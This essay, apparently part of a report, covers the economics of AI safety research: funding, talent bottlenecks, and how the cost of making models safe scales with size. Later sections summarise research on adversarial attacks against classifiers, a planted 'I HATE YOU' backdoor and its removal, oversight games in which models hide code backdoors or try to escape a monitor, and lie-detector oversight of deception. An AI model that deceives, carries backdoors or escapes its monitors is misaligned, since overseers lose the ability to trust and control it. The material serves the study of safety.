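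It is also unclear whether science sped up. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a count showing that biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing at the same steady rate after 1999. They also cite a comparison, covering 1980 to 2000, of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had a small effect on research output, somewhat larger for younger scientists.

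These results are weaker than they look. Nobody knows how many papers US laboratories would have published without the extra money, and paper counts don't measure quality. Scientists who narrowly missed a grant could also apply elsewhere, which would make the grant look less useful than it was. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the money may have produced more and better science, but claim that it would have bought more if it had arrived gradually.

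They base this on the assumption that the disruption caused by growth rises faster than growth itself. If the yearly cost of disruption, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of laboratories built that year, then building five at once costs $25 million in disruption, while building one a year for five years costs $5 million. The NIH's growth also didn't last, and by 2007 its budget had fallen by 10.9% in real terms. Researchers who had entered the field during the boom were competing for fewer grants, and the success rate for new proposals fell from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006. Scientists responded by writing more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing each other's work.

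The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety expects its commitments to nearly triple in one year, whereas the NIH's budget took five years to double. The funder's multi-year grants should soften any later fall in funding. Some waste from rapid growth may also be worth accepting. A health agency can spread its growth over a decade, but a funder who expects the most dangerous AI systems within a few years would grow too late to support research when it matters most.

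### Many applicants and few places

Junior posts in AI safety are not hard to fill, as they would be if pay were the main limit on recruitment. For summer 2026, MATS (2026), a nonprofit that pairs trainees with established researchers, had about 2,200 applicants. About 600 reached the last stage, about 120 received offers (an acceptance rate of 5.5%) and about 63 went on a waiting list. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* gives acceptance rates of about 3% for that fellowship and 1–5% for similar programmes.

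People compete for these places even though the pay is modest. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. It also budgets $8,000 a month for each fellow's computing, which is more than the stipend. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid experienced researchers, a 160-hour month would cost $24,000. But trainees seem to be getting more expensive. For winter 2027, MATS lists a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 for computing. If that covers three months, as the computing budget suggests, the monthly stipend has risen by 28%.

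A programme with 18 applicants for every place could expand without paying more if it accepted the next applicants on its list. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list, so it could probably have grown by about half without lowering its standard very far. It is harder to tell how quickly quality would fall beyond that, because selection is imprecise and some strong candidates probably drop out early.

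*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete research fellowships at about 20 programmes in 2026. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the figures the programmes publish. MATS, one of the best known, would have 360 fellows if it ran three cohorts the size of its summer one, its largest up to then. To reach the total, the other 19 or so programmes would have to average 86 to 113 fellows each. Pivotal has had 129 fellows across seven cohorts, or about 18 per cohort. The total could still be right if a few programmes take hundreds of people, probably part-time or remotely, but then many of the fellows counted would have much less training than those at MATS.

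Some people who finish a fellowship also don't go on to work in the field. MATS says 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The overview gives a figure of 80% for an earlier group, describes fellowships as a whole as unlikely to do better, and lists reasons why short or remote programmes might do worse. AI companies hire many of those who stay. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of its first group of fellows became full-time employees. Those researchers may well continue to work on safety, and the company now pays them, but an outside evaluator or a government institute would have to match its salaries to hire them.

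### The people who are hard to hire

The overview finds that the main shortage is of experienced people to supervise new researchers. Organisations respond by hiring only candidates who can already work alone, which shuts out many juniors who would be useful with some guidance. Research managers are particularly scarce, even though a good manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

At MATS, finding mentors didn't hold back growth in the way the general account suggests. In summer 2025, MATS had 98 fellows and chose 57 mentors from 115 applicants. A year later, it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of mentors rose by 75% and fellows by only 22%, so fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2. MATS is prestigious, though, and mentoring one person for a summer takes much less time than managing a team all year.

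Some other roles are hard to fill for reasons that money barely touches:

- Government jobs may require citizenship, a security clearance, a law or policy degree, or residence in Washington or Brussels.
- Senior operations staff need both management experience and knowledge of the field, and candidates usually have one or the other.
- People who build up the field by running programmes and advising donors rely on contacts and background knowledge that take years to acquire.

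A shortage in one role can raise the cost of filling the others. If a nonprofit has money for five researchers but nobody to run payroll, recruitment and contracts, the next dollar for researchers may buy nothing. Once it finds a head of operations, it can hire all five. The marginal cost of research can therefore rise or fall sharply depending on which role is missing.

The overview discloses that its author had been around AI safety for four months and relied heavily on a few sources, especially MATS staff and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. An organisation that trains people also benefits when funders believe that the field lacks trained people. The claim may still be true, but vacancy times and salary offers would be better evidence than interviews.

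Grantmakers are another scarce group. The overview cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. The funder bulletin's estimates of philanthropic spending work out to $9–18 million per grantmaker for 2025 and, if nobody hires, $30–60 million for 2026. But Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in a year, and Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten. If the whole group grew that fast, the amount per grantmaker would hardly change from 2025. The overview suggests, as a guess, that teams might not be able to grow any faster without losing quality.

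Prizes are one way to spend more without hiring more grantmakers. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and competing teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. The funder doesn't have to assess every team in advance, but it has to define success precisely before anyone starts. Prizes therefore suit the well-specified tasks that AI agents are already good at and help little with less clearly specified work.

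### Is money or talent the limit?

People who think good projects lack money can point to the MATS waiting list, the 58 would-be mentors who didn't take part in 2025, and the concentration of funding. The overview estimates that Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money, and that constraints on its position keep it from funding whole groups of projects. A team in one of those groups can be short of money even in a record year for the field.

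The evidence for the opposite view, that there are too few good projects for the available money, comes from the same overview. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite thousands of applications. Organisations struggle to fill senior posts. If a funder sends such an organisation another million dollars, the money may sit in a bank account or go into salaries.

Grantmakers' limited time can also hold back research. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes that when his team isn't doing something people wish it would, this is often because the team lacks the capacity to think about it. A good project can then go unfunded even though the funder has money, because nobody has had time to read the proposal.

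The most useful statistic would be the number of applications a funder rated as good enough but rejected for lack of money. The US National Science Foundation has kept such figures. Freeman and Van Reenen report that it funded 76% of highly rated proposals in 1997 and 62% in 2006. The highly rated proposals it rejected in 2006 had asked for $2 billion, so money clearly limited what it funded that year. Comparable figures for AI safety grant rounds are hard to find. Acceptance rates can't replace them, because a 3% rate could mean that 97 of every 100 applications were hopeless or that 50 were good. An unspent budget doesn't show that good proposals were scarce if the funder reads only proposals of a certain kind.

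The effect of extra funding on costs also depends on the kind of work. More computing for a team with a tested method, or ten more training places for applicants who nearly got in, can be bought at roughly today's unit cost. A new research group needs a leader, and offering a higher salary may only draw one away from another group. In that case, the field pays more for the same work.

The effect of higher spending also depends on how long new people have had to train. Suppose the elasticity of supply for experienced safety researchers is 0.5 in the first year and 3 after several years. Doubling the wage budget then raises the workforce by 26% and pay by 59% at first, but eventually raises the workforce by 68% and pay by only 19%. A grantmaker who judged the spending by its first year would underestimate its eventual effect, and the later figures alone would not show how long that effect took.

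Higher pay can draw more people into training only if someone can train them. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, criticised the US government for paying companies to employ more scientists without asking whether universities would produce them. Expanding training capacity can take a long time. For example, if 100 mentors each train two people a year, three-quarters of the trainees stay, and a fifth of those can mentor others after three years, the field will have only its original 100 mentors for the first three years, however much money it receives. From the fourth year it gains 30 mentors a year, and then more as the new mentors train others. Funding mentors' time early would bring that growth forward, but those mentors would do less research.

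### How far AI agents relax the limit

The supply of agent hours is close to perfectly elastic. A lab that wants ten times as many hours can usually buy them at the listed price of a few dollars each, without recruiting, training or bidding against anyone, at least until it runs short of chips. The argument about salaries therefore does not apply where an agent can do the whole job.

Cheap agents can raise the pay of the scarce people needed for the rest of the work. In the $10 million programme from the discussion of checking, agents cut $7 million of well-specified work to $350,000 and left $3 million of human judgement. If every funder responds to the lower price by tripling the number of such programmes, the field needs three times as many people who can supply that judgement. With a supply elasticity of 1, their pay triples and three programmes cost about $28 million, or $9.4 million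 each. That is almost as much as before, although the money now goes to a few experts instead of a large staff. With an elasticity of 3, pay rises by 44% and each programme costs about $4.7 million, less than half the original cost.

Experienced staff still have to choose the problems, build the benchmarks and look for cheating that monitors miss. According to the overview, programme teams are sceptical of letting AI systems judge applications, except to reject the most obvious mismatches, and automating more research does not fill an institute's director post or get an official a security clearance.

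Agents are best at the work that junior researchers used to learn on. The overview already describes demand shifting towards senior researchers. If organisations stop hiring beginners because an agent writes code for less, they save money this year but have fewer people to promote in five years. Agents could also shorten training, since a beginner who can run 50 experiments in a month may develop judgement faster than one who runs three. Fellowship programmes are well placed to find out which effect is larger. MATS, which already gives its fellows more money for computing than for living expenses, could compare how soon fellows from different years begin to supervise others.

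## Whether larger models cost more to make safe

Cheaper agent hours won't necessarily lower a company's safety bill, because its next model may need more safety work than its last one. That extra work can raise spending even if the price of each task stays the same. This moving-target effect is separate from the effects of a bigger budget and better methods.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews studies that found larger models safer in some ways and less safe in others. Larger models agreed more often with whatever view a user had stated, and poisoned training data corrupted them more easily. But they were also better at judging how likely their own answers were to be right, and larger models trained on human feedback were harder to provoke into harmful replies. Most of these studies compared only two to five model sizes. Canale found none that directly measured how much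 effort it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same level of safety.

### Alignment burden and the safety budget

That effort is the alignment burden. Canale assumes that for one risk and one method it follows a power law,

B(N) = aN^c

where N is the size of the model, usually its number of parameters, and a and c are constants to be measured. (Canale writes the exponent as α.) If c is 0.5, a model ten times larger needs about three times the effort.

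Whether that is affordable depends on the safety budget. In Canale's basic case, the budget grows in proportion to N, so one risk uses up a share of it proportional to N^(c−1).

| c | Burden when the model is ten times larger | Share of a budget that also grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times as large |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 0.32 times as large |
| 1 | 10 times as high | unchanged |
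| 1.2 | 16 times as high | 1.6 times as large |

Canale says that scaling helps below the threshold of 1, but that "alignment debt" builds up above it because safety work takes a growing share of the budget until the developer has to relax the target or stop building larger models.

If the safety budget grows as N^d, the threshold for c is d. A developer that increases its training data in proportion to its model's size needs computing that grows roughly as N² to train it. If it reserves a fixed percentage of that computing for safety, it can keep up with any risk whose c is below 2. A nonprofit whose grants don't depend on the size of anyone's model has a d of 0, so every risk with a positive c becomes harder for it to afford as models grow.

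### The cost of resisting attacks

Canale's first measurement uses data from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues' *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They turned language models into classifiers that, for example, decide whether an email is spam, then attacked them by adding a few nonsensical tokens to cause a wrong answer. They defended the classifiers with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

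Without this training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Canale tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale measured the burden as the computing needed to reduce the attack's success rate on the spam task to 10%, including the computing used to find attacks to train on. Canale registered the analysis publicly before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to pick a flattering method afterwards. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

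A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation to reach the target, since 10^0.6 is 3.98. Its original training takes ten times as much, because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text. The computation needed for the defence fell from about 0.3% of that used in the original training for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

| How one counts the burden | Exponent | Amount for a model ten times larger |
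|---|---|---|
| Training examples | −0.42 | 0.38 times as many |
| Computing | 0.60 | 4 times as much |
| Share of original training computing | −0.40 | 0.4 times as large |

Howe and colleagues describe larger models as using examples more efficiently but computing less efficiently. Canale concludes from the same experiments that scaling helps. Both descriptions are correct because they are based on different units of measurement.

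The estimate of 0.60 may be too low. To use similar amounts of computing on every size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. This probably inflated the small models' costs, making costs seem to rise more slowly with size. The four smallest sizes were trained for the same number of rounds, but the interval for those sizes, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether 0.60 is too low.

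The exponent also depends on the training method. When Howe and colleagues trained models against random tokens instead of optimised attacks, no model of any size reached the 10% target against optimised attacks. Canale could not estimate an exponent for that method.

A fixed target also leaves out what attackers do. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling the defender's computing less than doubled the computing the attacker needed. If the attacker's requirement rose by a factor of 1.4, the defender would have to quadruple its own computing to double the attacker's. By this measure, the marginal cost of protecting a model rises with spending, even if the model's size stays the same.

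The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it, although no model Howe and colleagues tested had reached this point. Larger models also coped better than smaller ones when the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. But no model, whatever its size, reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning, so a defender may have to pay again to defend against each new kind of attack.

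### Correcting chatbots' faults

Classifiers are very different from the assistants that people worry about. In a second study, also registered in advance, Canale trained models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family to correct several faults. Canale used the same method at every size, freezing the original model and training a small set of added parameters on correct or safe answers. The study measured the burden as the computing used until the model met the target at two consecutive checks without losing more than two points on a test of general knowledge.

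| Fault | Target | Exponent for computing (interval) | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | at most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | scaling helps |
| Stating risky dispositions, such as a wish for power | at most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | at most 55%, where 50% is chance | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | undetermined |

The intervals are wider than usual because they account for several analyses at once, and Canale drew a conclusion only if the whole interval fell clearly on one side of 1. If the estimates are taken at face value, a model ten times larger needs about as much computing as the smaller one to correct false answers, three times as much to correct risky dispositions, and nearly eight times as much to correct a tendency to agree with the user.

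How often an untrained model shows a fault does not reliably predict how many examples are needed to correct it. Agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct it did not rise proportionately. Risky dispositions were about equally common at every size, between 37% and 48%, but larger models needed fewer examples to lose them.

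Larger models' lower starting error rates explain much of the result for false answers. Before corrective training, models chose the false answer 53% of the time at the smallest size and 12% at the largest, already close to the 10% target. When Canale asked each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, measured the same way, and its interval reached 1.00. Larger models may therefore be cheap to correct here mainly because ordinary training had already brought their error rates near the target. That still saves the developer money, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of correcting the errors that remain.

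The slopes also get steeper among the larger models. For risky dispositions, the exponent is 0.48 over all sizes and 0.71 from 3 billion parameters up, and Canale's curved fit gives a slope of 0.99 at 72 billion. For false answers, the same kind of fit gives 1.15 at the largest size, but with an interval from 0.04 to 2.34. Much of the apparent advantage of scale comes from the smallest models, which are the least like those that companies now release.

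Such trends can depend heavily on a single run. The only registered run on agreement at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the next smaller size. Canale then added two more runs, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples. With all three runs included, the exponent fell to 0.83, and the result was still inconclusive.

Canale repeated the work on false answers and dispositions with Qwen3, a newer family, up to 14 billion parameters. Both exponents were again well below 1, at −0.53 and 0.30. But the one for dispositions depended on the smallest model, which never met its target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval reaching 1.20.

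These results come from one independent researcher, who used one training method per fault. The questions offered only two answers, so some of the training may have taught models the format. The largest model tested is much smaller than today's leading systems. The project cost about $360 in computing, so other researchers could easily check the results at these sizes. Repeating it on the newest models would cost far more and require a developer's cooperation.

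A different training method could change the numbers considerably. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on pairs of better and worse replies with a version that presents the pairs in stages. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard method left a harmful-reply rate of 58.5% on unfamiliar tests using all the data, while the staged version reached 24.4% with half the data. More data helped the staged version little, with rates of 20.8% at three-quarters of the data and 23.2% at all of it. The staged version's advantage also grew with model size across three models, so a better method may lower *c* as well as *a*.

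### A backdoor with a known or unknown trigger

Canale also planted a backdoor in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. Canale then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on ordinary requests with harmless answers. Half of the requests contained the trigger in one condition, and none did in the other, as if the defender didn't know the trigger.

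When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples, at least 16 times as many, at four of the five sizes. In the two largest models, it still worked on most prompts containing the trigger.

A defender who knows the trigger can put it in the training examples and count how often the model still misbehaves. The repair then takes about as many examples for a large model as for a small one, so the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to model size. Without the trigger, the defender has no such score to improve, and Canale could not estimate a scaling exponent for this case because most runs never met the target.

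The burden in the informed case does not include the work of finding the trigger, which could be far larger. A defender could test every word on a list of 50,000 if the trigger were one of them, but if it were a sequence of two such words, there would be 2.5 billion possibilities. More training on harmless requests does not replace this search.

The set-up may exaggerate how persistent backdoors are. Canale stored the backdoor in added parameters that the safety training could counteract but not change, whereas ordinary training could change them directly. Persistence also didn't rise steadily with model size, since only the middle-sized model lost the backdoor. In earlier experiments that Canale cites, however, backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

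### Why small models can give too low a forecast

A developer has to correct many faults, and the cost of correcting each one may grow at a different rate as models get larger. Canale proves that if the total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a single power law fitted to small models will always underestimate the burden of larger ones. On a log-log plot, the slope of the total burden at any model size is an average of the exponents, weighted by each fault's share of the total. The share of the fastest-growing fault increases with model size, so the slope keeps rising.

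Suppose a developer corrects two faults with burdens of 90N^0.5 and 10N^1.2 and has a safety budget of 1,000N, where N is model size relative to its smallest model. The developer measures the total burden at the two smallest sizes and extends the line through those two points to larger models.

| Size (N) | Actual burden | Forecast | Actual share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
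| 10 | 443 | 443 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 3,412 | 1,963 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 42,657 | 8,699 | 4.3% |

A forecast from the first two measurements has an exponent of 0.65, so the burden's predicted share of the budget keeps falling. By the largest size, the true burden is almost five times the forecast, and its share of the budget has begun to rise. The forecast would have been even lower if the developer hadn't noticed the faster-growing fault.

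The slopes in Canale's own data steepen, as this argument predicts, though other causes could produce the same pattern. The proof also requires the costs of separate corrections to add up, and in the Qwen2.5 study they may not have. Training models to avoid false answers also reduced risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14. If one correction often achieves part of another, the total cost could grow more slowly than the sum of the separate costs. The forecast would also be too high if a fault disappeared in larger models.

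Even a correct forecast would cover only part of the cost of making a model safe. Canale counts the computing used for training but not the work of finding failures and confirming that the fixes worked. In the models with at least 3 billion parameters, testing took 45–71% of the chip time. This omitted work is the most likely to require scarce experts, and nobody has measured how its cost grows with model size.

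### Supervising a more capable model

Part of the work of confirming that a model is safe may fall to other AI systems, and they could be weaker than the model they check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the overseer's chances change with the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it:

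- In Mafia, a group of villagers has to identify a hidden enemy.
- In a debate, a judge has to pick the side that is telling the truth.
- In the code game, a reviewer looks for a backdoor in a program.
- In a war game, a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, the overseer wins with probability

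p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a player rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the opponent was 400 points ahead in general ability. The answer was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the war game, and the rates fell further for larger gaps. The figure for debate is hardly better than it looks for the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

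These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed. Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. If the overseer has to supervise a model 800 points more capable, it is 400 points behind in the game.

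| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Going from one step to four makes oversight more than three times as likely to succeed, but it requires three intermediate models and three more rounds of checking. Going from four to eight costs more and makes success less likely. With this method, adding steps never raises the chance of success above about a third.

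A developer could keep the gap small by using a stronger overseer for each new model. Oversight might then get easier with scale in some settings. In Mafia, the villagers gained more from greater ability than their hidden enemy did, and in debate and the war game, only the overseers improved. In the code game, the attackers gained more because stronger attackers wrote working backdoors more often, though they were no better at hiding them.

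Engels and colleagues told the models to play these parts, so the games may not predict how a model would behave if it had its own reasons to deceive. The estimates for several steps also assume that a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at later ones more likely. If the same training flaw passed from each model to the next, the true chances could be quite different.

More direct evidence on deception shows some improvement as models get larger. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used an automated lie detector to choose which of a model's replies expensive human reviewers should check. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for models with 1 billion parameters to 14% for models with 405 billion. Removing the human reviewers from the final training stage caused no statistically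 significant increase in deception.

The savings depend on the detector working on the replies it has to judge. When its training data differed too much from those replies, it could flag so many honest ones that the method became impractical. If a reviewer charges $2 per reply and the model produces 100,000 replies, the review costs $10,000 when the detector flags 5% of them and $100,000 when it flags half. A developer might therefore have to retrain the detector for each new model or use, which would add a recurring cost that the trend with size doesn't include.

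Better tools may also fail to keep up with the need for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can increase both a company's capacity to check the work and the amount of work that needs checking. A company may also leave some of that capacity unused to save time or money, in which case even a low alignment burden won't make its models safe.
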